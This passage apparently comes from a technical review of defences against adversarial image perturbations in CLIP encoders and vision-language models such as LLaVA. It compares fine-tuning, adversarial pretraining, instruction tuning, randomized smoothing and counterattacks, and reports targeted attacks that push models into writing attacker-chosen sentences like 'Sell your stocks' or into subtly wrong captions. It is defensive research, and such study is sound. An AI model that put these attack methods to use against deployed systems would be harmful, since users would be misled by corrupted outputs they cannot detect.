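On the larger ViT-L/14, the caption method lost its advantage under attack, averaging 24.7% accuracy over 12 datasets compared with 25.5% for FARE. This is due to PCAM, a dataset of tissue images with two possible answers. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM both before and after the attack, as a model would if it always gave the same answer, while the caption method fell from 60.7% on clean images to 28.4%. Without PCAM, the caption method leads FARE by 24.3% to 23.5%, still a much smaller gain than on ViT-B/16.

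Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on text output in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. They trained on COCO, which has captions written by people. Their method, DAFT, adds to FARE's loss a term that compares the image's own caption $c^+$ with the most similar wrong caption in the batch, $c^-$:

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \max\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^-)) - \cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^+)) + 0.2,\ 0\big)$$

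The term is zero once the right caption scores 0.2 higher than the wrong one. Wang and colleagues also retrained TeCoA and FARE on COCO, so the scores below are comparable with each other, but not with those of encoders trained on ImageNet. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 samples per dataset, using APGD at 4/255, first at half precision and then at single precision. Captioning scores are averages over two datasets, and question-answering scores are averages over four.

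| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 3.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 20.9 | 43.0 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 82.7 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 32.7 | 47.5 | 24.5 |

DAFT scores about two points higher than FARE on captions for attacked images and about two points lower on captions for clean ones. Its gain on questions is under one point. At 8/255, it still leads FARE by 1.8 points on captions and 1.4 on questions. Most of its robustness comes from the FARE term. At 2/255, the caption score is 39.2 with the FARE term alone, 30.1 with the caption term alone, and 41.5 with both.

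Two of the study's other comparisons are hard to interpret. Replacing captions with class labels lowered the caption score to 26.3, but all three averages in that row are identical to those of PMG-AFT, an older method based on TeCoA. The row may therefore describe PMG-AFT rather than DAFT with only that change. Choosing the *least* similar wrong caption lowered the score to 6.7. Wang and colleagues think this comparison was too easy to teach the encoder anything, but the FARE term should then have kept the score near 39, unless the test left that term out.

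On clean images from VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind photographers, all the retrained encoders unexpectedly beat the original CLIP, scoring 42.4% to 42.6% against 38.8%. Many VizWiz photographs lack the information needed to answer the question, so the correct reply is "unanswerable". A model that extracts less detail might give that reply more often, though the study did not check this.

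### Combining TeCoA and FARE

If TeCoA is better on the classes it trained on and FARE on everything else, one encoder might learn from both. CARE, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, trains two copies of CLIP side by side, one with each loss. It also gives each copy an extra target taken from the other. On clean images, the FARE copy has to match the TeCoA copy's class scores, and the TeCoA copy has to match the FARE copy's image vectors. This keeps their weights close enough to average. After every step, a third encoder moves slightly towards the midpoint:

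$$\theta_{\text{CARE}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{CARE}} + 0.001\,\frac{\theta_{\text{TeCoA}} + \theta_{\text{FARE}}}{2}$$

Only this third encoder goes into the finished model. The training takes 83 hours instead of 50.

To compare TeCoA, FARE and CARE fairly, Nguyen and colleagues retrained all three on the small ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and attacked them with AutoAttack at the same perturbation size. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent.

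| Method | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 57.8 | 28.6 | 40.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE | 52.7 | 19.1 | 47.6 | 23.5 |
| CARE | 61.1 | 25.4 | 49.1 | 25.6 |

CARE has the best clean accuracy in both settings and the best robust accuracy on unfamiliar data, but it is three points behind TeCoA on attacked ImageNet images. TeCoA is also much stronger than FARE on ImageNet. Outside ImageNet, FARE leads TeCoA by seven points on clean images but by only half a point under attack. With ViT-L/14 trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA did better on these other datasets, with 27.0% against FARE's 20.5%. FARE may therefore be better known for preserving CLIP's knowledge than for robustness that transfers.

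With shared targets on ViT-L/14, the FARE copy ended up slightly better than ordinary FARE everywhere. The TeCoA copy improved from 75.2% to 77.3% on clean ImageNet images but fell from 54.2% to 50.5% elsewhere. It overfitted more, even though part of its loss pulled it towards the FARE copy.

CARE's results in LLaVA-1.5-7B are weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues give the same scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE as the original FARE study, and their description of the attack does not mention the final single-precision stage, so CARE may not have faced the same attack. At 4/255, CARE scored 31.9 on captions and 23.0% on questions. On clean images, where the attack doesn't matter, CARE beat FARE on captions (84.2 against 82.0) but trailed it on questions (45.0% against 48.0%).

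### Training through a small language model

AdPO's loss depends on the text a language model generates from the encoder's vectors, whereas the previous losses use only the vectors. Running LLaVA's own language model in every training step would take a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues connected CLIP to a smaller language model with 450 million parameters. They trained the encoder in this setup on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 2/255, and then moved it into LLaVA-1.5-7B.

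The method borrows from preference optimisation, which trains language models on pairs of better and worse replies. For each photograph, the trainer computes an adversarial version with FARE's loss and has the model describe both. The description of the clean image, $y_w$, counts as the better reply, and that of the adversarial image, $y_l$, as the worse one. With $\pi$ for the probability the model gives to a text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability before training, the first loss is

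$$L_1 = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - 0.1\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid z)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It rewards the encoder for keeping the good description of the clean image likely and making the bad description of the adversarial one unlikely. That leaves a gap, since a model can stop giving one wrong description and start giving another. A second loss therefore raises the probability of the good description when the model sees the adversarial image:

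$$L_2 = -\sum_t w_t \log \pi(y_w^t \mid y_w^{<t},\ z)$$

The weight $w_t$ is the model's current probability for token $t$, so tokens with higher probability count for more. The training step treats this weight as a constant. Removing the weights lowered clean accuracy from 73.6% to 70.0% and robust accuracy from 52.3% to 41.1%. The full method's figures match AdPO's VQAv2 results at 2/255.

AdPO's main comparison with FARE has the same problem as CARE's. Liu and colleagues list FARE scores identical to those in the original study, but the APGD attack they describe lacks the single-precision stage and the targeted answers "Maybe" and "Word". Those additions can change the result completely, as they did for the undefended LLaVA on VQAv2. At 4/255, AdPO scored 47.6 on COCO and 37.6% on VQAv2.

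Better evidence comes from tests where no scores could be reused from the FARE study. When LLaVA was attacked at 8/255, four times the training budget, AdPO scored 42.5 on COCO and 22.5% on VQAv2, compared with 25.2 and 10.1% for FARE. Liu and colleagues also applied both methods to Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different kind of encoder. They do not give the attack budget for that test, but it was probably the training budget of 2/255.

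| Dataset | Original, clean | FARE, clean → attacked | AdPO, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 124.3 | 118.5 → 61.8 | 124.8 → 78.3 |
| Flickr30k | 82.3 | 74.3 → 35.2 | 82.2 → 50.6 |
| TextVQA | 79.3 | 65.1 → 20.8 | 79.2 → 37.2 |
| VQAv2 | 84.3 | 73.8 → 34.7 | 84.1 → 48.5 |

AdPO lost almost no performance on clean images, and the same was true with InternVL3.5. Its margins over FARE are far larger than DAFT's or CARE's, but they all come from one research group. They were also measured with plain APGD, so a stronger attack could shrink them. A stronger attack would not change the clean scores, which are the more unusual result.

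According to Liu and colleagues, targeted attacks against AdPO work best when the false description is close to the true one. In one example, an attack made the model describe a frisbee in a woman's hand as a plate but left the rest of the description correct. A user would be unlikely to notice such an error.

### Targeted attacks that succeed more often

Adversarial fine-tuning can make some attacks more successful. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applied TeCoA and FARE to ALBEF and BLIP, two models used to search for images by text and for text by image. The attacks tried to make an image match a wrong text chosen by the attacker. On COCO at 4/255, APGD succeeded in 14.5% of text-to-image searches against the undefended ALBEF, 25.7% after TeCoA and 32.3% after FARE. On Flickr30k, the success rate against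 BLIP rose from 86.4% to 88.9% after TeCoA and 92.4% after FARE.

Tian and colleagues suspect that adversarial training moves image vectors and text vectors apart, which makes it easier to match an image with a wrong text. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which images and texts are more widely scattered after training, but such plots can distort distances. The explanation also doesn't fit well with the results on ALBEF, where FARE did worse than TeCoA even though FARE's loss keeps image vectors near their original positions.

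Both defences also faced larger perturbations than they were trained on. Tian and colleagues trained them at only 1/255 to keep clean scores high, then attacked at 2/255 and 4/255. Training still made ordinary PGD less successful against ALBEF on COCO and lowered the average success rate of untargeted attacks. Averaged over several untargeted attacks and both budgets, FARE cut the success rate by a relative 13% on ALBEF and 22% on BLIP.

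Nothing similar has appeared in LLaVA. Liu and colleagues ran targeted APGD for 10,000 iterations at 4/255, using five target sentences with 20 images each. The attack made the model write the target sentence in all 100 cases with the original CLIP, in three with FARE and in none with AdPO. Making a model write an exact sentence is harder than making an image match a wrong caption, so the two results do not contradict each other. However, robustness in a model that writes text does not guarantee robustness in a search engine built on the same defence.

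### Robustness in the first layers

TeCoA, FARE and their successors update every layer of the encoder. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is necessary by replacing parts of the standard CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting from the input and working forward. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised robustness under AutoAttack at 4/255 from zero to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention part of the first block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

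These numbers are high enough to treat with caution. Nguyen and colleagues measured 64.1% for the complete FARE encoder on the related Caltech101 dataset, with the same attack and budget. Either Caltech256 was much easier in this setup, or the attack was weaker, or the percentages are shares of the full encoder's robustness. The ranking of the layers is probably more reliable than the exact values.

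Nie and colleagues found that the patch layer had become a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and weakens fine detail, where much of a small perturbation lies. They also found that the first attention block's output barely depended on the image. Its output for a plain white image had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its output for 500 random images, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Both changes fit the layer-by-layer divergence that Chen and colleagues found in LLaVA, since a perturbation that the first layers suppress has less chance to grow.

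The deeper layers seem to account for much of the loss in accuracy. On Flowers102, a dataset outside the training data, both clean and robust accuracy gradually declined as more layers were replaced with FARE's. On ImageNet, the early replacements raised robustness but lowered clean accuracy, so they still involve part of the trade-off.

Nie and colleagues built on this with R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed component to the first block that imitates the unresponsive attention. The component can come from the standard CLIP's response to a white image, from an existing robust encoder, or from training on about 2,000 adversarial images. Nie and colleagues report that R-Adapt uses 640 times fewer training images than FARE and beats it by 10.8% in clean accuracy and 4.4% in robust accuracy, averaged over 16 classification datasets.

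If the result holds up, FARE loses much of its clean accuracy because it retrains layers that did not need it, not because robustness requires the loss. AdPO also suggests that the loss is avoidable, since it keeps nearly all of LLaVA's clean score even though it updates the whole encoder. A fair test of R-Adapt, as of any defence that processes the input, has to compute the attack through the blur and the fixed component.

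## Adversarial pretraining and training of the whole model

FARE and its successors adversarially fine-tune a CLIP that has already learned from 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs. The alternative approach uses adversarial images while the encoder is still learning to match images with captions, on web-scale data, and then trains the projector and language model around it. This takes far more compute, but the encoder's output doesn't have to match the original CLIP's, because no other component depends on it yet.

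### Double Visual Defense

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial images in two rounds. The first produced an encoder called ΔCLIP. Its training data was DataComp-1B, a very large web collection of captioned images, with half of the captions original and half written by a model. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(t_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

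where $B$ is the number of images in the batch, $\phi$ the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $\tau$ a learned scaling constant. A mirror-image term makes each caption pick out its own picture. The loss has the same form as TeCoA's, except that captions replace the 1,000 class names. The text encoder had learned from clean data beforehand and stayed fixed.

Every attack step adds computation, so most of the training used small images. The encoder processed about 5.1 billion samples at 112 × 112 pixels with two attack steps each, then 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps, and finally 128 million at 336 pixels with four. The attack budget was 4/255 at first and 8/255 in the last phase. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and used more than 2,000 times as many samples as FARE's two passes over ImageNet.

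The second round is adversarial instruction tuning. In the last stage of LLaVA's normal training, the projector and language model learn to answer questions about images. Wang and colleagues attacked each image to make the correct next words improbable, and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. They trained one version with perturbations of up to 4/255 and another with up to 8/255. They also kept training the encoder, at one twentieth of the normal learning rate.

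### What the headline gains measure

The study's abstract gives gains of about 20% on ImageNet, 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering, all of which are differences in points rather than relative changes. On ImageNet at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of 1,000 attacked images correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE, a gain of 17.5 points over the best earlier encoder.

For the other two figures, the table gives LLaVA's scores on clean images, then under attack at 4/255, then under attack at 8/255. The attack was the staged sequence from the FARE study. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

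| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 78.8 / 2.3 / 1.1 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 / 41.1 / 25.0 | 50.9 / 22.5 / 14.9 | 61.8 / 31.3 / 22.4 | 19.5 / 10.5 / 5.1 |
| FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 62.6 / 30.0 / 16.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 | 26.2 / 10.2 / 4.2 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary tuning | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 80.0 / 62.2 / 44.6 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 | 42.7 / 29.8 / 17.7 |
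| ΔCLIP, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 63.3 / 47.2 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 | 43.3 / 31.1 / 19.4 |
| ΔCLIP, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 66.0 / 57.0 / 45.0 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 32.4 / 22.5 |

The figures of 30 and 20 seem to come from Flickr30k and TextVQA, where the margins are smaller. On COCO, the best new model leads the best old one by about 50 CIDEr points at either budget, and on VQAv2 it leads by 30 points or more.

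Nearly all of this comes from the encoder. Adversarial tuning at 8/255 helps most on VQAv2 under attack at the same budget, where it adds 11.3 points, but it lowers clean scores by 11.5 points on COCO captions and 14 on Flickr30k captions. Tuning at 4/255 lowers clean scores by at most 3.5 points, and its gains under attack are mostly between one and five points.

ΔCLIP is also robust on subjects outside ImageNet, where the fine-tuned encoders had been weak. Its accuracy across nine other classification datasets averages 73.0% on clean images and 56.3% under attack at 4/255, compared with 56.6% and 23.8% for FARE. On pictures of car models, its accuracy drops only from 91.7% to 88.0% under attack, while FARE's falls to 12.7%. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP scores 5.0% under attack, less than FARE. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are hard for classifiers, its clean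 accuracy is 46.1%, far below the 77.5% of OpenAI's CLIP. OpenCLIP, an ordinary encoder that also learned from public web data, scores 46.5%, so adversarial training may not be the cause of that gap.

The comparison is uneven in ΔCLIP's favour. ΔCLIP is a larger encoder than TeCoA and FARE, it was trained on different data, and its last training phase covered perturbations of 8/255, twice the size of those used to train the older encoders.

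### Targeted attacks and unhelpful answers

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the models write one of six sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", using ten images for each sentence. With a perturbation of 4/255 and 5,000 iterations of APGD, every attempt succeeded against the original CLIP and none succeeded against any adversarially trained encoder. With a perturbation of 16/255, the attack succeeded in 65.0% of attempts against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA, 20.0% against the model tuned at 4/255 and 3.3% against the one tuned at 8/255.

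An attack may make a caption worse even if the model doesn't output the attacker's target sentence, so the study also scored the captions generated under attack. At 4/255, the average score was 65.2 for TeCoA, 80.4 for FARE and 121.1 for ΔCLIP with ordinary tuning. The low attack success rate against TeCoA at 16/255 is therefore probably partly due to its tendency to generate captions that have little to do with the picture.

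These success rates are likely too low. Wang and colleagues found one success in 60 attempts against FARE at 8/255. Malik and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 iterations on a FARE encoder retrained at higher resolution, and most attempts at 8/255 succeeded. A longer attack might also succeed more often against ΔCLIP.

At 16/255, some perturbations computed on the adversarially tuned models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, although nothing in the search specified drawing letters. Putting parts of the sentence in the picture was apparently the easiest way to make these models write it.

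### Which encoders carry their robustness into LLaVA

Malik and colleagues remove some of the unevenness. They took public encoders that had been adversarially trained in different ways and built LLaVA-1.5-7B around each with the same procedure. They included a FARE encoder of the same size and resolution as their main candidate. Every encoder, including FARE, therefore had a projector and language model trained to work with it.

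Training a LLaVA for each candidate is expensive, so they first looked for a cheap test of which encoders were worth it. They froze each robust encoder $\phi_r$ and learned one matrix $W$ to convert its vectors into those of the standard CLIP encoder $\phi_c$, by minimising

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(1-\cos(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i))\big)$$

This conversion made it possible to classify pictures by name by comparing the image vectors with CLIP's text vectors. An encoder passed if it still classified well under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255. A single matrix cannot add information that the encoder lacks, so a good result means that the encoder's features already contain roughly what CLIP's text vectors represent.

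The encoders AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, trained on adversarial web images with captions and then on adversarial ImageNet photographs, did well. Four encoders trained only on ImageNet did much worse. Malik and colleagues then built LLaVA models with AdvXL-H, AdvXL-G, ViT-B/16 (one of the four weaker encoders) and AdvXLCLIP-L, which had the web-scale training but not the ImageNet step. The scores below are averages over two captioning sets and four question-answering sets, and the attacked scores were measured under APGD-Ensemble at 8/255.

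| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
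| AdvXL-G | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web pairs | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L restores 41% of the captioning score that the original model loses under this attack, compared with 12% for FARE. On questions, it restores 48%, compared with 26% for FARE. Both encoders have the same architecture, so size cannot explain the difference. A larger version, AdvXLCLIP-H, does only a little better, averaging 44.2 on attacked captions, so ΔCLIP's larger encoder probably accounts for only a small part of its lead over FARE.

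The alignment test correctly predicted the results for the three encoders that went through both steps, but that is a small sample, and the two that passed are closely related. ViT-B/16 is also much smaller than the other two, which would hurt its performance whether or not its training included captions.

The same limit applies to a broader conclusion in the study, that adversarial training on images *with text* is the decisive factor, not scale alone. ViT-B/16 differs from the AdvXL encoders in size, amount of data and lack of captions. Separating these factors would require an encoder trained adversarially on web-scale images without text, which the comparison does not include.

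There is better evidence that the ImageNet step does harm. AdvXLCLIP-L is smaller than AdvXL-G but has higher averages in every column. The gap is widest in reading text, where LLaVA scores 39.0% on clean TextVQA images with AdvXLCLIP-L and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. TeCoA and FARE were also weak at reading text after training on ImageNet.

AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage over FARE does not extend to VizWiz, where FARE scores 23.9% under the ensemble attack and AdvXLCLIP-L scores 23.0%. This may be because the correct answer on VizWiz is often "unanswerable".

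Malik and colleagues also ran the ensemble attack on AdPO, whose large margins over FARE had been measured under weaker attacks. AdPO still beat FARE on COCO and VQAv2, but both remained far behind the encoders trained at web scale. AdvXLCLIP-L also helped in OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and feeds the image to it differently.

### Adversarial instruction tuning

Stage 1 of LLaVA's training updates only the projector, using image-caption pairs. Stage 2 updates the projector and the language model, using instructions and questions. Malik and colleagues left the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder fixed and, in Stage 2, attacked each image with three steps of PGD at 4/255 before training on it. The table compares this with ordinary training with the same encoder.

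| Test | Captions, ordinary | Captions, adversarial | Questions, ordinary | Questions, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.1 | 92.1 | 51.9 | 49.4 |
| APGD, 4/255 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| APGD, 8/255 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| APGD-Ensemble, 8/255 | 41.6 | 43.5 | 25.9 | 30.2 |

The tuning lowers performance on clean images and has no effect on robustness against plain APGD at 4/255, but gains appear as the attack gets stronger. The 4.3-point gain on questions is fairly secure because it comes from 2,000 images and appears on all four datasets. The 1.9-point gain on captions is not much larger than chance could produce. On COCO alone, though, the tuned model led by three to four points at each of three budgets under the ensemble, so a small real gain is more likely than none.

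Whether the tuning is worthwhile depends on how often the model will be attacked. If a share $q$ of its images are adversarial at the strength in the last row, the tuned model answers more questions correctly on average than the untuned one only when $4.3q > 2.5(1-q)$, or when $q$ exceeds about 37%. For captions the threshold is about 68%. A developer who expects mostly ordinary images would do better to keep the robust encoder and skip the tuning, unless errors under attack do much more harm than other errors.

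### Why the same tuning fails on ordinary CLIP

Malik and colleagues applied the same adversarial tuning to a LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder. Its average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Robustness also fell. Under plain APGD at 4/255, the captioning score dropped from 9.6 to 3.3 and question-answering accuracy from 14.0% to 8.4%, and under the ensemble attack both were close to zero. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial tuning on a LLaVA with standard CLIP and report that the model collapsed completely.

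A likely reason is that the vulnerability was in the vision encoder, and training the other components could not fix it. With the standard encoder, a perturbation of 4/255 can change the visual tokens so much that they describe a different image. The language model then has to produce the right answer from the wrong description. The easiest way to lower the loss is to rely less on the visual tokens and more on the prompt and on common answers. This hurts performance on clean images, where the tokens are correct, and doesn't make the model robust, because an attacker can still exploit its remaining reliance on the image. The tuned model's clean COCO score of 77.4 shows that it still used the image to some extent.

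With a robust encoder, the visual tokens of an attacked image still mostly represent the original image. The language model can then learn to interpret slightly distorted tokens, which is much easier.

Despite these two failures, adversarial tuning can work from ordinary CLIP, as FARE shows. FARE gains robustness because its training changes the encoder itself and gives it a direct target for every image. Malik and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder fixed in their failed runs. Double Visual Defense did train the encoder, but its low learning rate may have changed the encoder too little.

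### Which parts should learn

Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, Malik and colleagues used adversarial images in both Stage 1 and Stage 2. Under the ensemble attack, the model scored 42.0 on captions and 30.7% on questions, compared with 43.5 and 30.2% when only Stage 2 used them. The extra attack steps in Stage 1 gave no clear benefit.

Training the encoder during adversarial tuning did more harm, lowering the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, although clean scores were slightly higher. The encoder had become robust by training on far more images than instruction tuning provides, and brief further training with a three-step attack seems to have weakened that robustness. Wang and colleagues also trained the encoder and still gained robustness, but their encoder learned very slowly and they did not compare it with a fixed one. The two results are consistent if only larger changes to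 the encoder do harm.

Giving the language model tokens from both an ordinary encoder, for detail, and a robust one improves performance on clean images but loses most of the robustness. In a separate set of fully fine-tuned models, LLaVA with AdvXL-G scored 110.4 on clean COCO images and 93.2 under APGD at 4/255. Adding the standard CLIP encoder raised the clean score to 125.9 but cut the attacked score to 18.1. An attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's tokens, and the language model cannot distinguish them from accurate ones. Pairing two robust encoders, AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, gave about the same robustness as either one alone.

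### Missed objects and invented ones

Both studies use POPE to check whether robust training makes LLaVA hallucinate more on ordinary images. Malik and colleagues report average F1 scores of 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE, 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues also found the highest score with CLIP (85.9) and the lowest with FARE (77.8), while their three ΔCLIP models scored between 83.0 and 84.8.

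However, F1 combines two kinds of error. Malik and colleagues also report accuracy for some encoders, so the two can be separated there. Accuracy is $(1+r-f)/2$, where $r$ and $f$ are again the shares of present and absent objects that the model confirms. Solving this together with the F1 formula for each part of POPE and averaging the results gives the following.

| Encoder | F1 | Present objects missed | Absent objects confirmed |
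|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.4 | 19% | 6% |
| FARE | 77.1 | 34% | 6% |
| AdvXL-G | 82.4 | 21% | 13% |

FARE makes LLaVA overlook more of the objects that are present, but not invent more. AdvXL-G has a better F1 score than FARE, yet it leads LLaVA to confirm about twice as many absent objects. Malik and colleagues conclude that AdvXL-G controls hallucination much better than FARE, but their figures show the reverse if hallucination has its usual meaning of reporting things that are absent. Adversarial tuning raised the F1 score of AdvXLCLIP-L by 1.4 points, though the score alone does not show which of the two errors changed.

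### Fog and low contrast

Another drawback doesn't show up on clean benchmarks, because they contain mostly clear photographs. Malik and colleagues applied common kinds of image damage at five levels of severity and measured the share of the COCO score lost between the mildest level and the worst.

| Damage | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
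| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 47% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

AdvXLCLIP-L tolerates most of this better than FARE, as the study emphasises, but both do far worse than the ordinary CLIP encoder in fog or at low contrast. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small differences in pixel values. Fog and low contrast shrink the real differences in a scene, so the encoder may ignore those too. The drops on VQAv2 follow the same pattern but are smaller. At low contrast, the drop is 37% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 13% with CLIP. For a camera that has to work in bad weather, this loss might outweigh the gain in robustness to attacks.

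### Random noise at the time of use

Many who deploy these models can't retrain them, so researchers have looked for defences that don't change the weights. The simplest is the random noise that greatly helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, and Malik and colleagues studied why it works.

They compared the visual tokens of clean images with those of adversarial images with added noise. As the noise increased, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise thus moved the tokens back towards the correct description, while the same amount of noise hardly changed the tokens of a clean image. An adversarial perturbation is a precise arrangement of small changes, so random noise disrupts it but leaves the content of the image recognisable. In the adversarially tuned model, noise did not change the similarity, which was already so high that it had little room to improve.

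The protection does not hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Malik and colleagues give no scores for such an attacker, so how much of the benefit would remain is unknown.

Noise can provide a mathematical guarantee if the defender runs the model many times and takes the most common answer, a method called randomized smoothing. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer comes up with probability at least $p > 1/2$. The standard result is that no perturbation $\delta$ can change that answer as long as

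$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds whatever the attacker knows. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method from classifiers to models that write text.

However, the guarantee limits the total length of the perturbation rather than the change per pixel, which is a severe restriction for full-size images. With noise of half the pixel range and $p = 0.99$, the safe length is about 1.2, whereas changing every value of a 336 × 336 image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 9.1. The proof does not cover such perturbations, though smoothing may well stop them in practice.

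### Counterattacks

Other defences compute a correction for each image instead of drawing it at random. The method TTC, short for test-time counterattack, treats the incoming image $x'$ as possibly adversarial and searches for a small change of its own that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from where it is:

$$\max_{\|\delta_c\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_c} \|\phi(x'+\delta_c)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

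The idea is that an attacker has pushed the image into a bad region and any strong push will get it out. *ATAC* points out that moving the image away from the wrong meaning need not bring it any closer to the right one.

*Diversifying Counterattacks*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tries to improve the search. Its method, DOC, adds to each gradient direction $g$ a random direction at right angles to it, and then averages over successive steps:

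$$d = g + \lambda r_\perp, \qquad m_t = \mu\,m_{t-1} + (1-\mu)\,d$$

The image moves in the direction of the signs of $m_t$, for four steps and by at most 4/255 in total. The extra randomness keeps the search from settling on one narrow escape route. The study tested a small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on 16 classification datasets at an attack budget of 4/255. The average accuracies in per cent were:

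| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | C&W attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 55.6 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 13.0 |
| DOC | 58.3 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 17.1 |

DOC is a little over half as accurate under AutoAttack as under PGD. Another table in the same study lists its AutoAttack accuracy as 25.9%, with no explanation for the difference. The average loss on clean images is small, but accuracy fell from 59.7% to 41.9% on ImageNet and from 87.4% to 74.1% on pet photographs. A ten-point rise on satellite images raised the average.

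The study also reports that DOC is much stronger than adversarial fine-tuning, with FARE at only 3.8% under PGD. But it used a version of FARE trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of small pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained FARE on the full ImageNet and measured 23.5% under AutoAttack on 13 datasets, with the same type of encoder and the same budget. The datasets differ slightly, but a properly trained FARE may well be more robust than DOC.

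A counterattack can damage a clean image, so DOC estimates which images need one by adding weak noise and measuring how much the encoder's output changes direction. DOC is described as taking a large change as a sign of an attack, which agrees with what Malik and colleagues saw in LLaVA. But the published formula gives images with a large change the *weaker* counterattack. That would make sense under TTC's original assumption, which Fu and Zhang summarise as adversarial images being "falsely stable". The two observations could both be right if the encoder's output for adversarial images changes little under very weak noise but much more under stronger noise.

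Choosing the strength of the correction is a similar problem, because the defender does not know the attacker's budget. *ReACT-CLIP* finds that earlier methods fix their correction for a narrow range of budgets, and it sets the strength separately for each image. To decide whether to correct an image at all, it measures how much the predicted class probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted or cropped. They stay stable for clean images and vary more for adversarial ones.

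Most of these results also depend on the attacker not knowing about the defence. Under this assumption, *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds noise adapted to the frequencies in each image, reports a gain of 52 points for CLIP at 1/255 and a loss of only one point on clean images.

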